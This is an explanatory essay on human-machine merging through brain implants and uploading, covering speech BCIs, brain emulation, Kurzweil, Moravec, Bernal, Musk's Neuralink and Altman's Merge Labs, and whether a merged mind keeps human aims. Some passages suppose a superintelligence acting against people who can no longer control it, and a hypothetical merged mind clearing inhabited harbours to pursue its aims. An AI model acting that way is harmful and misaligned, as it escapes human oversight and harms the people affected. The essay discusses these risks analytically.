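# Merging humans with machines through brain implants and uploading, and whether the merged mind would keep human interests

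## Implants, uploading and what it means to keep human interests

Merging with machines means joining a person to a computer so closely that the two act as one system. Some proposals involve implanting devices in the brain that exchange signals with a computer. Others involve uploading, which means moving the mind itself onto a computer. Surgeons already implant fairly modest devices in people with paralysis, but nobody has uploaded a person.

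Much of the interest in merging comes from the prospect of machines that think better than people do. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed intimate links between people and computers as one of four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. He thought this route was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already done the hardest part of the work in humans. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) counted merging among the more promising medium-term options for dealing with dangerous AI. Whether a merged mind would still look after what people care about depends a good deal on the kind of merger and on what "looking after" means.

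### Reading from the brain

A brain-computer interface records from the brain, stimulates it, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which a fine electrode close to a neuron can record. In many people with paralysis, the neurons that would move the hand or the tongue still fire, but the pathway to the muscles is damaged. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes implanted brain-computer interfaces as a way to bypass that damage.

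In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed one such implant for nearly two years. The participant was a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 2023 surgeons placed four small silicon arrays, each with 64 electrodes, in the part of his cortex (the brain's outer layer) that controls speech. Wires run from the arrays to sockets on his skull, and from there to a cart of computers.

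The computers sample the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds, they produce two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all. The first is how many times the voltage crossed a set threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron has fired. The second is the strength of the signal in the frequency range where such pulses appear.

A decoder then turns these numbers into speech sounds. Every 80 milliseconds, this neural network outputs a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English and one for silence. To train it, the researchers had the man try to say sentences shown on a screen. Because they knew which sounds he was trying to make, they could adjust the network until its output matched them. The training data later included sentences from his own conversations that he had marked as correct. The network keeps adjusting during use because the brain signals drift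 from day to day.

Finally, a language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence given those sounds. The words appear on the screen as he tries to speak, and a synthesiser can read them out in an imitation of his voice before the illness. Separate decoders let him move and click a computer cursor by imagining movements of his right hand. He has used this equipment to talk at home at about 56 words a minute.

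Even here the machine supplies part of the result. The neural signal leaves some sounds uncertain, and the language model fills them in with what is probable in English, so a mistake can still be grammatical. The man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". He can correct such errors with his eyes or the cursor, and he still judges whether the text matches what he meant.

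The implant picks up attempts to move, which are a small part of what goes on in a mind. But the boundary between these attempts and other mental activity is not perfectly sharp. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* addresses a concern shared by researchers and prospective users that a speech decoder might also pick up words people say to themselves without meaning to voice them.

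### Writing to the brain

Implants can also send signals into the brain. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews implants that pass currents of a few to a few hundred millionths of an ampere through electrode tips in the cortex. Each pulse has two phases of opposite sign, so that charge does not build up and damage the tissue. The current makes neurons around the tip fire, mainly by activating their axons, the long fibres that carry signals from cell to cell.

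Early researchers pictured the activated tissue as a sphere and described its size with the formula *I* = *kr*², where *I* is the current, *r* the distance from the electrode and *k* a constant. By that formula, activating tissue twice as far away takes four times the current. Later imaging instead showed a sparse scatter of active cells, whose spread depends on the direction of the fibres and the types of cell nearby. The same pulse can therefore have different effects at two neighbouring sites.

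The sensation a person feels depends on where the electrode sits. In the touch area of the cortex, stimulation produces tingling or pressure that seems to come from a particular patch of skin. In the visual area it produces spots of light, and one blind volunteer could tell simple shapes and letters apart when several electrodes fired in a pattern. Engineers have also combined an implant that reads brain signals with one that stimulates the brain, so that a person moves a robotic hand through the first and feels its grip through the second.

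Stimulation does not reproduce natural sensation, because the current bypasses the normal chain of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and sets off patterns of firing that the senses would not produce. An artificial touch can fade in less than a minute under continuous stimulation. But stimulation can be useful without copying natural activity. Hu and colleagues describe rats that learned to find hidden targets using an infrared sensor whose readings arrived as pulses in the touch cortex, and the rats could still feel their whiskers. They learned this in structured tasks with training and rewards, so the result does not show that a brain can take in any signal it is sent.

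Deep brain stimulation is a related technique that uses electrodes placed well below the cortex to act on brain networks at a larger scale. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions.

### Moving a mind onto a computer

An implant leaves the brain in place. Uploading would produce an upload, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, and could happen in two main ways.

The scan-and-copy route aims at whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts. Researchers would record the living brain's activity, map its structure, and then build a working model with a simulated or robotic body that lets it sense and act.

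Present methods of mapping a brain destroy it. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals after death, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people check the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Researchers have finished several for adult fruit flies but none for a mammal. A connectome mostly lacks the molecular detail that sets how strong each connection is, which is one reason recordings from the living brain also matter.

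Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside the system, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The chatbots that some companies sell as "digital selves" are simulations in this sense, while an upload is supposed to be an emulation.

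Gradual replacement would swap the brain's neurons for artificial substitutes one at a time, while the brain kept working. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the version that writers discuss most. A microscopic robot attaches itself to a single neuron and tracks how the cell responds and which others it connects to. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes over that neuron's work, perhaps by sending the processing to a computer by radio. The procedure then moves on to the next cell, until after hours, months or years it has replaced every neuron. If each substitute did its job perfectly, the person would behave as usual throughout. No such robots exist. But unlike scan-and-copy, gradual replacement has no moment at which the original stops and a copy starts, and that difference matters to the question of whether the person survives.

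*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works on the brain's own principles and gradually integrates with it. Sotala and Valpola start from the claim that most of the cortex runs variations on one basic procedure, so an artificial region following the same procedure could take part in thinking much as a natural region does. Once connected, the brain and the device would have to learn what each other's signals mean, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or years, about as long as recovery from a brain injury.

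As the natural cortex aged, memories and functions could shift into the exocortex until the person lived mostly or wholly there. An exocortex can therefore end in uploading, though it need not, and it would not by itself replace the brain regions outside the cortex. Sotala and Valpola think a device would need millions of connections, far more than the 256 electrodes of the man in the speech study. For comparison, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain has 200 to 250 million axons.

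### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, a system more capable than large organisations of people. If a person merged with a superintelligence by either definition, the machine half of the merged mind could be far more capable than the human half.

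Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), much current research aims only to make systems behave as intended, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Merging a person with a machine complicates alignment because the user becomes part of the system, and her intentions may change with it.

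### Three senses of keeping human interests

People who ask whether a merged mind would keep human interests may have any of three things in view.

One sense of keeping human interests is retaining the person's aims, so that the merged mind still wants what the person wanted. This means roughly that the person's projects and attachments continue to guide the larger mind. It must allow for some change, since otherwise ordinary growing up would fail the test.

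Keeping human interests can also mean that the merged mind protects the interests of people who have not merged. Vinge hoped for "benign treatment" of those who stayed unaltered, but he worried that amplifying individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". He pointed out that humans carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and that a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder.

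Another question is whether there would be a continuing subject, meaning someone, ideally the same person, who still has experiences and can benefit. Chalmers separates whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be the same person as the original. It could be conscious without being the same person, just as a perfect twin would be conscious without being the person it resembles.

Merging could preserve a person's own aims, her concern for others or her existence as a conscious subject without preserving all three. Suppose that Ruth, who owns a shipping firm and is decent to her neighbours, merges with a superintelligence. The merged mind might skilfully pursue her plan to dominate the freight trade but, having lost her regard for others, clear several inhabited harbours to do it. It might instead lose all interest in ships and devote itself to the welfare of the unmerged,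 so that other people are safe but nothing Ruth wanted for herself gets done. Or Ruth might still be conscious and enjoying herself but care only about the properties of prime numbers, having lost both her old aims and her concern for her neighbours.

On some theories of consciousness, a mind could also pursue aims without experiencing anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many of their skills to non-conscious modules that they would stop experiencing anything. Sotala and Yampolskiy also observe that a population of uploads defending humanity against dangerous AI would be useful even if the uploads felt nothing, or were not the people they had been copied from. But someone deciding whether to be uploaded would care most about whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

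Growth threatens more than one of these at once. Vinge reasoned that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing or repeat itself, and he asked of the enlarged mind, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

### Five positions on merging

Transhumanists, who want technology to carry people past their biological limits, generally expect those who merge to keep their aims. The inventor Ray Kurzweil foresees brain-computer interfaces, then tiny robots in the brain, and finally full uploading. Others recommend merging as protection because they think people who keep pace with AI are in less danger from it, and the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed uploading as a way to keep up. The replacement argument opposes both views. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis put it in terms of processing power: the electronic part of a hybrid would so outweigh the biological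 part that the result would hardly differ from a pure machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a person whose mind grew through an extension built like the brain itself might stay roughly human-like and keep their original values. Some philosophers maintain that the person would not survive uploading. Chalmers leans the other way, but he takes their view seriously enough that he says he would hesitate before destructive uploading.

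## The transhumanist case that people who merge carry their aims with them

Transhumanists usually describe merging as something people would do to themselves, for their own reasons. They see the merged mind as an older and more capable version of the person who chose to merge, much as an adult is of the child they once were. They see no special reason why it would stop caring about what that person cared about.

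### From Bernal to Vinge

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body and then leaving it. The brain would live on in a rigid cylinder. An artificial heart and lungs would supply its blood, and its nerves would connect to optical instruments, microphones and mechanical limbs. Bernal reasoned that once surgeons could join a nerve to an electrical device, they could join one brain to another in the same way.

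Bernal thought that brains in permanent contact would eventually work as a single organism. New members would replace older ones as they died, and by then the group would already share the dying members' memories and feelings. In time synthetic parts would replace brain cells too, which he thought could happen without interrupting consciousness. He expected the resulting life to keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

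Moravec's *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), describes how a person might move from a brain to a computer without losing consciousness. He was disappointed to think that people might live for eons only to have far cleverer machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. In his story, the patient is awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with instruments on the surface of her brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and detect pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon writes a program to model this layer and adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost exactly.

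In Moravec's transfer, the patient also gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the neighbouring neurons and feed them the program's output, so a small part of her nervous system runs on the computer. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the program is connected to a new body. Chalmers describes a version that goes one neuron at a time.

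Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence included AI, computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He called the route through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and expected much of it to look mundane, such as teams of people and computers entering chess tournaments. A link into the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would greatly help some stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places.

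The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and that knowing their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. He hoped for this but did not argue that it would happen.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil set out a schedule for fulfilling such hopes. The physicist Stephen Hawking had recommended that people keep up with machines through genetic engineering and direct connections to computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) dismissed genetic engineering as too slow, since the altered children would first have to grow up and their neurons would still be far slower than electronics. He supported direct connections and wanted to make them with nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream. The nanobots would spread throughout the brain, exchange wireless signals with neurons, and add many trillions of connections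 to the brain's existing hundred trillion or so.

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. By his figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every year, which makes it about a thousand times greater after ten years. He gave the example of the Human Genome Project at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017 (*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*). After seven years the project had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics expected it to take 700 years. Kurzweil reckoned that 1 percent was only seven doublings short of the whole, and the project finished seven years later.

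The rule is harder to apply to brain implants. The man in the speech study has 256 electrodes. Reaching a trillion connections from there would take about 32 doublings, which even at one a year would not be complete until the 2050s. Kurzweil could answer that nanobots are a different technology and need not develop from electrodes, but then the past growth of electrodes, or of computers, is little evidence of when nanobots will arrive.

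His prediction of human-level AI has held up best among the steps he has dated. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass for a person in an unrestricted typed conversation. He recalls that when Stanford held a conference on the forecast, the experts' consensus was that it would take hundreds of years, and a quarter of them said it would never happen. In a 2024 interview on *Science Friday* he kept the date but thought it would probably happen sooner. As of late 2026, AI systems have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2029 no longer looks rash.

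Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain have been less accurate. In 2001 he expected researchers to finish reverse-engineering it within thirty years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. That date has passed without them. Researchers haven't even finished a connectome, a complete map of neural connections, for a mammal, though the models Kurzweil had in mind, of how each region works, might not need one.

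He also expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and most of people's intelligence to be nonbiological in the 2030s. By 2017 he expected the nanobot link in about 2035, and he again named the 2030s in a TED talk that NAB Amplify reported around the release of his 2024 book. No one has yet built a nanobot that can exchange signals with neurons in a living person. On his dates, people would live alongside human-level machines for about six years before they could connect to them in this way.

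Uploading comes last in the sequence. In the questions and answers that accompany the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that nanobots in the capillaries will "ultimately" scan the brain from inside, so that engineers can recreate it in a faster medium. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he suggests that people may one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. In a passage from the same book that *Nautilus* quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he predicts that people will rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s.

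Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity, the point at which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He has been less consistent about how much merging will multiply human intelligence by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying a billionfold, while the website of *The Singularity Is Nearer* gives the figure as a millionfold. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86 percent accurate, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* some independent estimates were much lower.

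### A right to change oneself

Besides making these forecasts, transhumanists also claim that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to merge. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) includes a declaration that supports morphological freedom, "the right to modify and enhance one's body, cognition, and emotions", and lists uploading among the things people should be free to use or refuse.

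The researcher Anders Sandberg derives this right in the same volume from the rights to life and to seek happiness. He argues that people can exercise neither unless they are free to act, and that freedom to act means little if someone else controls their bodies. He concludes that people have a right to their bodies, which must include a right to change them because happiness may require it. Sandberg extends the argument to the mind. Since thinking is something the brain does, he argues, freedom of thought implies freedom to alter the brain.

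Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. If Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it. The right also protects people who do not want to change. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing every disabled person, including those who have made the disability part of who they are. Someone with morphological freedom could refuse the cure, and by the same reasoning could refuse to merge.

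Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He lists deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems among the special cases in which it is hard to say what a person has freely chosen, and adds that every ethical system has messy borders. That is a reasonable defence of the right in general, but with merging, such changes may be the norm. Suppose that Ines, a historian, has an implant that delays boredom so she can work longer. A year later she finds dinner with her friends hardly worth the interruption. She is pleased with the implant, but it has partly shaped the motives with which she judges it, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that her old aims survived.

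Morphological freedom, the right to alter oneself, includes the right to drop an aim, so it does not require that people's aims survive merging. Sandberg expects people's ideals and values to change as they grow, and he defends their control over that change.

### Small steps under the person's control

Kurzweil expects people to reach the Singularity through "a great many small steps", each modest and apparently benign. Moving gradually ought to help them keep their aims. Someone who disliked the effect of an upgrade could pause, or go back while her own brain could still manage without it. And a long series of small changes need not make her feel like a different person, since most adults still see themselves as the person they were at eight, despite all that has changed.

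Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that human ancestors gained extra cortex about two million years ago, which made language, music and humour possible. He thinks simulated cortex in the cloud will add another layer. The earlier enlargement is an encouraging precedent for his case because it left older wants in place, and people who write symphonies still get hungry and fall in love. But the enlarged brain still depended on a body that had to eat and reproduce, and a mind that ran mostly on distant computers would have less need of those wants.

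Small steps can also add up. Suppose that each upgrade changes 1 percent of what a person cares about and that the changes never cancel out. After 100 upgrades about 37 percent of her original concerns would remain, and after 200 about 13 percent, though she might not have noticed a loss at any single step. Real changes could be much smaller or could level off. But small steps protect her aims only if she compares the result with where she started, not just with how she was before the latest upgrade.

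Moravec's button allows this sort of comparison, because the patient can switch between the program and her own tissue, but it works only during the copying. By the time the upload begins to improve itself, there is no tissue left to check against, and in Moravec's account the improvements begin immediately. The upload increases its speed a thousandfold and finds everything around it unbearably slow, so it edits its capacity for boredom. Its thoughts then grow so involved that it needs more memory. Later it exchanges memories and skills with other minds, because theirs are often better. Moravec writes that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences."

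The upload chooses each of these changes, but by the end little of the original person remains. Moravec does not consider this a failure. He compares it to the way people already pick up skills and attitudes from one another, and he seems content for a person's memories to survive in other minds. His argument supports merging, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wants her own projects to keep guiding the mind she becomes.

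Bernal doubted that people's aims would stay the same. He wrote that people pursue a future they desire and are changed by getting there, so that "becoming different we desire something new". He also thought that people would probably alter their bodies without considering the effects on their minds, and that this might wreck the whole organism or greatly enlarge its grasp. He still welcomed the experiment, because he considered such daring the essential quality of life.

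### Descent from human thought

Kurzweil's other reason for confidence is that he believes all advancing machine intelligence derives from human intelligence. In 2001 he argued that it does so both because people design the machines and because engineers borrow from the workings of the brain. He saw AI as the next step in the evolution of a single human and technological civilisation. In 2017 he said it is "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars". In his 2024 book, as quoted in *Nautilus*, he writes that the AIs become part of us, so "it is we who will be doing those things".

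This argument has some merit. A system that learns from human writing starts out with human concepts, unlike an alien machine. But a descendant can inherit abilities without inheriting aims, just as a forger may learn everything about a painter's brushwork and care only about the money.

Evolution is the awkward example. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more surviving descendants, and this gave people appetites for food, sex and company and a strong attachment to their children. Those appetites led to offspring under the conditions in which they evolved. Yet few people try to have as many children as they can. Many use contraception, and hardly any men donate sperm as often as possible, although doing so could give them many more descendants. People now satisfy these appetites for their own sake, even when no offspring result.

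Some transhumanists celebrate this. Moravec looked forward to a culture that would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". Bernal observed that some creatures had begun eating or breathing to survive and ended up living to eat or breathe. He thought people might likewise come "to live to think instead of thinking to live". If people can outgrow the process that made them, minds descended from people might outgrow human concerns in the same way.

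One weakness of the comparison is that evolution has no foresight and never tried to pass anything on. People can decide what their products should want, test them and correct the failures. Vinge thought that humans could not prevent the Singularity but were free to set its initial conditions, as someone might nudge an avalanche. Kurzweil similarly held that people could shape the outcome to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are".

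This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the history of evolution proves that human aims must vanish. But if aims survive because people choose well what to pass on, then that choice protects them, and descent only provides the opportunity to make it. Kurzweil seems to accept this when he talks about bias, since he does not want machines to inherit everything. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI systems pick up prejudices from the people they learn from, and that researchers are working to remove those prejudices, so a machine might end up less biased than its teachers.

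Choosing well also takes skill, and Vinge admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Parents who choose carefully what to teach their children are still surprised by them. Researchers know less about the aims of AI systems than parents know about their children's aims.

Merging has one advantage over building a separate machine, because the human remains a working part of the system and can object when the rest of it pursues aims she dislikes. How much this helps depends on how much influence the human part keeps, and Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that the biological portion would eventually become "pretty trivial".

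### Objections to merging even if it works

Some critics would oppose merging even if everyone's aims survived it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued that equal rights rest on a nature that all people share, so if some people remade themselves into something else, everyone else's claim to equal treatment would weaken. The bioethicist Leon Kass, as Sandberg summarises him, fears that the new biomedical techniques will replace humanity with designed, sanitised creatures. Many people feel a more immediate revulsion at the thought of a brain in a cylinder, and Bernal admitted feeling it himself while imagining the changes he proposed.

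Sandberg answers that if there is a human nature, the wish to define and change oneself is part of it, and that people without this wish would be unlike any culture on record. He sees no contradiction in a human nature that includes the wish to overthrow it. Kurzweil goes further and defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations, and succeeds. Both make a fair case that wanting to change is human, but neither shows that whatever results is worth having. By Kurzweil's definition, a mind with no affection or sense of humour would still be human as long as it kept overcoming its limits, which gives little reassurance to someone who worries, as Kass does, about what would be lost.

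Sandberg and Kurzweil both respond to concerns about equality by arguing that technology gets cheaper. Sandberg adds that new techniques now spread in much less than a human generation, and that regulation can keep their prices artificially high. In 2005 Kurzweil put the delay between the first wealthy buyers and everyone else at about a decade, and expected it to shrink to two or three years by 2025. He gave the mobile phone as an example.

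But a phone makes its owner little or no better at getting ahead of people who have none. Kurzweil also says that nonbiological intelligence doubles in capability every year. At that rate, someone who merged three years after the first people would have an eighth of their capacity, and would stay at that fraction for as long as the doubling continued. Falling prices would eventually let everybody merge, but the first to do so might have set the terms by then.

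Bernal thought humanity could split, with perhaps a tenth of the population, mostly scientists and technicians, transforming themselves and the rest staying as they were. The transformed might reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. Or they might move into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed. He thought the scientists' attachment to their fellow humans made such a split unlikely at first, but he expected that attachment to weaken as they gained wealth and independence. "Their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity," he wrote. Bernal's scientists would have kept their original aim of finding things out, and the people in the zoo would be one of the things they studied.

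## The argument that joining AI would protect people from it

Bernal thought that people who had transformed themselves might one day keep everyone else in a zoo. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has a similar fear about AI. He told the blogger Tim Urban that people would have to merge with it or fall behind and become useless, or something like house cats. "A house cat's a good outcome, by the way," he added. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), which draws on Urban's interviews with Musk, explains why Musk thinks an implant could make a superintelligence less dangerous.

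### A third layer of the mind

Musk assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence whether or not doing so is wise. In 2015 he told Urban that people shouldn't build one. Two years later he said that his warnings clearly hadn't had any effect, so he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good". He worried that a small group might monopolise AI, or that it might act against people who could no longer control it.

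He also thinks people are already partly machine. He describes the mind as having a limbic system (the older brain regions behind drives and emotions) and a cortex that reasons and plans. Phones and computers, in his view, form a "tertiary layer" that stores information and does calculations. He repeated the idea to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, saying "you're actually already a cyborg", as quoted in muskwiki's *Merging with AI*.

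Musk says the weakness of this third layer is the slow link to it. Someone using a phone has to express everything she wants by moving two thumbs. Over a link that slow, an AI would do nearly all its work without her. A brain implant with a much faster link would let her and the AI think together, until the AI no longer seemed separate. It would then relate to her cortex as her cortex now relates to her limbic system.

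Urban compares this to hunger. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and he expects that someone whose AI solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". Disagreeing with the AI would feel like an internal debate, as when people argue with themselves about whether to start work. The idea suddenly made sense to Urban one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both.

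Musk thinks merging would make people safer, because the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. He also wants everyone to have an AI extension, so that billions of merged people would decide the future together. He says one Superman with a terrible character would be less of a threat if everyone came from Superman's home planet.

But power can be spread widely without implants. Musk co-founded OpenAI in the hope of doing this through open research, and people could also use equally powerful AI systems through keyboards. Spreading power can also be dangerous. Urban expects many powerful people to keep one another in check, but this works only if defending is about as easy as attacking. If a billion people could each design a lethal virus, one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

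Urban asked whether even a whole-brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". He also said that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of the interface. That condition now looks hard to meet. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be using implants in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* flatly rejected that forecast. In June 2026, The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* reported his talk of "superhuman cybernetic abilities" but still described trials in patients with paralysis.

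*The Merge* (2026), Ashlee Vance's story for *LIFE* magazine, profiles the first of those patients, Noland Arbaugh. He lost the use of his body below the neck in a lake accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a Neuralink robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. He can now move a cursor and play chess on a laptop by thinking about where he wants things to go.

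Arbaugh's implant only picks up attempts to move, like the implant in the speech study, so Vance's description of him as having AI "fused right into his brain" overstates what it does. If Arbaugh consults a chatbot, he still does so through a screen, and the implant does not give the chatbot his aims.

### Altman's essay and Merge Labs

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives a different reason for merging in his essay *The Merge* (2017). He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, since only one can be. He therefore thinks a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", and wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". For him, merging could mean putting electrodes in our brains or just becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

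Getting humans and AI to care about one another's well-being is the hard part, and putting them on the same team does not guarantee it. Humans already belong to one species and have fought one another throughout history. Altman describes what a successful merge would look like but does not explain how the AI would come to care about people.

Altman's own example gives little reason to expect this protection. He believes the merge has already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He says he became extremely addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to resist. The algorithms behind those feeds were built to meet their creators' goals, and his daily use did not replace those goals with his own. If anything, the algorithms changed what he wanted. An AI that worked for its user instead of an advertiser might treat him better, but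 his protection would then come from its design, not from how closely he was joined to it.

In Altman's view, without a successful merge, humanity would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to a larger one. The Nation (2026) cites this passage as evidence that Altman does not expect humanity to exist in its present form for long.

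Musk has used the same image as a warning. In July 2020 he gave Neuralink's mission statement as "If you can't beat em, join em", according to Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. But in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he suggested that being the bootloader might count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. He continued to warn about AI's risks. This hope differs from the one he described to Urban, in which billions of people kept a say in what happened.

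Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build the interface. The company announced its launch in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), that was still its only funding round in late November, by which time Neuralink had raised about $1.24 billion in total.

Merge Labs says it wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", an idea its founders explained to Vance for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres and still pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but it detects neural activity less clearly than an electrode beside the neurons does. Merge Labs hopes to make this activity easier for ultrasound to detect by putting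 proteins into the neurons.

The company has not disclosed how it would deliver the proteins. Vance presumes it would use gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Treating one adult would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane that surrounds the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

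Blania says he became convinced that such a device mattered as much as human-level AI, because it would make the technology "meaningful to us" and widen people's experience. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI looks forward to "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". These claims are about what people could do and experience. Neither Blania nor OpenAI says the interface would make an AI share its user's aims, although Altman's essay had recommended merging as a way to avoid conflict.

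### More capable people

Supporters of merging often fail to distinguish three claims: that implants would make people more capable, that they would give AI systems better information about what people value, and that merging would itself align the AI. A person could believe that implants will improve her memory and still doubt that a superintelligence would care what she wanted just because it was connected to her.

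The claim about abilities is the easiest to accept. Urban imagines someone thinking of a question and seeing the answer in her mind's eye or, with a better interface, knowing it as if she had remembered it. The writer Ramez Naam told him it would be a very long time, if ever, before someone could download *Moby Dick* and immediately have opinions about it, as if they had read it. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), writes that people might hold eleven items in mind at once instead of seven, or send one another a complicated idea without explaining it.

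People with these abilities might be better at making AI powerful as well as at making it safe. As niplav points out, safety researchers would not necessarily get the devices before researchers who work on capabilities. Unless the implants made people wiser as well as cleverer, the effects could cancel out. A company could give safety work an advantage by supplying safety researchers first. However, Musk wants an AI extension for everyone who would like one, and Merge Labs wants as many people as possible to use its technology.

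Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) that enhancement could not keep people competitive with human-level AI for more than a few weeks or months. AI would keep improving rapidly while the brain stayed much the same, so a human-machine hybrid would soon be effectively an AI system. He thinks enhancement could still help if it came early enough and improved people's initial decisions, such as how to align the first human-level systems.

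This benefit is narrower than the one Musk promises, but it could still be large. A researcher who noticed a flaw in an early system's training might prevent a disaster even if she could not follow anything its successors did. But she would need the implant before those early systems arrived, and Shulman does not expect much enhancement by then.

### Reading values from the brain

Implants might also help an AI learn what people want. niplav describes an arrangement in which the AI presents a person with possible outcomes and the implant detects how desirable she finds each one. The AI then looks for ways to bring about those she rates highest. She could rate outcomes with a keyboard, but the implant might be quicker and pick up reactions that she would struggle to put into words. Musk similarly says that he can picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need many words to describe it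 even roughly.

People have conflicting reactions, which would make it hard for an AI to read their values from their brains. Urban imagines eating a ninth sweet in a row while the planning part of his brain reacts with horror. One set of electrodes might record delight and another dismay, and the AI's designers would have to decide which reaction expressed his values. niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to store a person's ultimate goals separately from her habits and the means she uses to reach them, so there may be no distinct goals for an AI to read.

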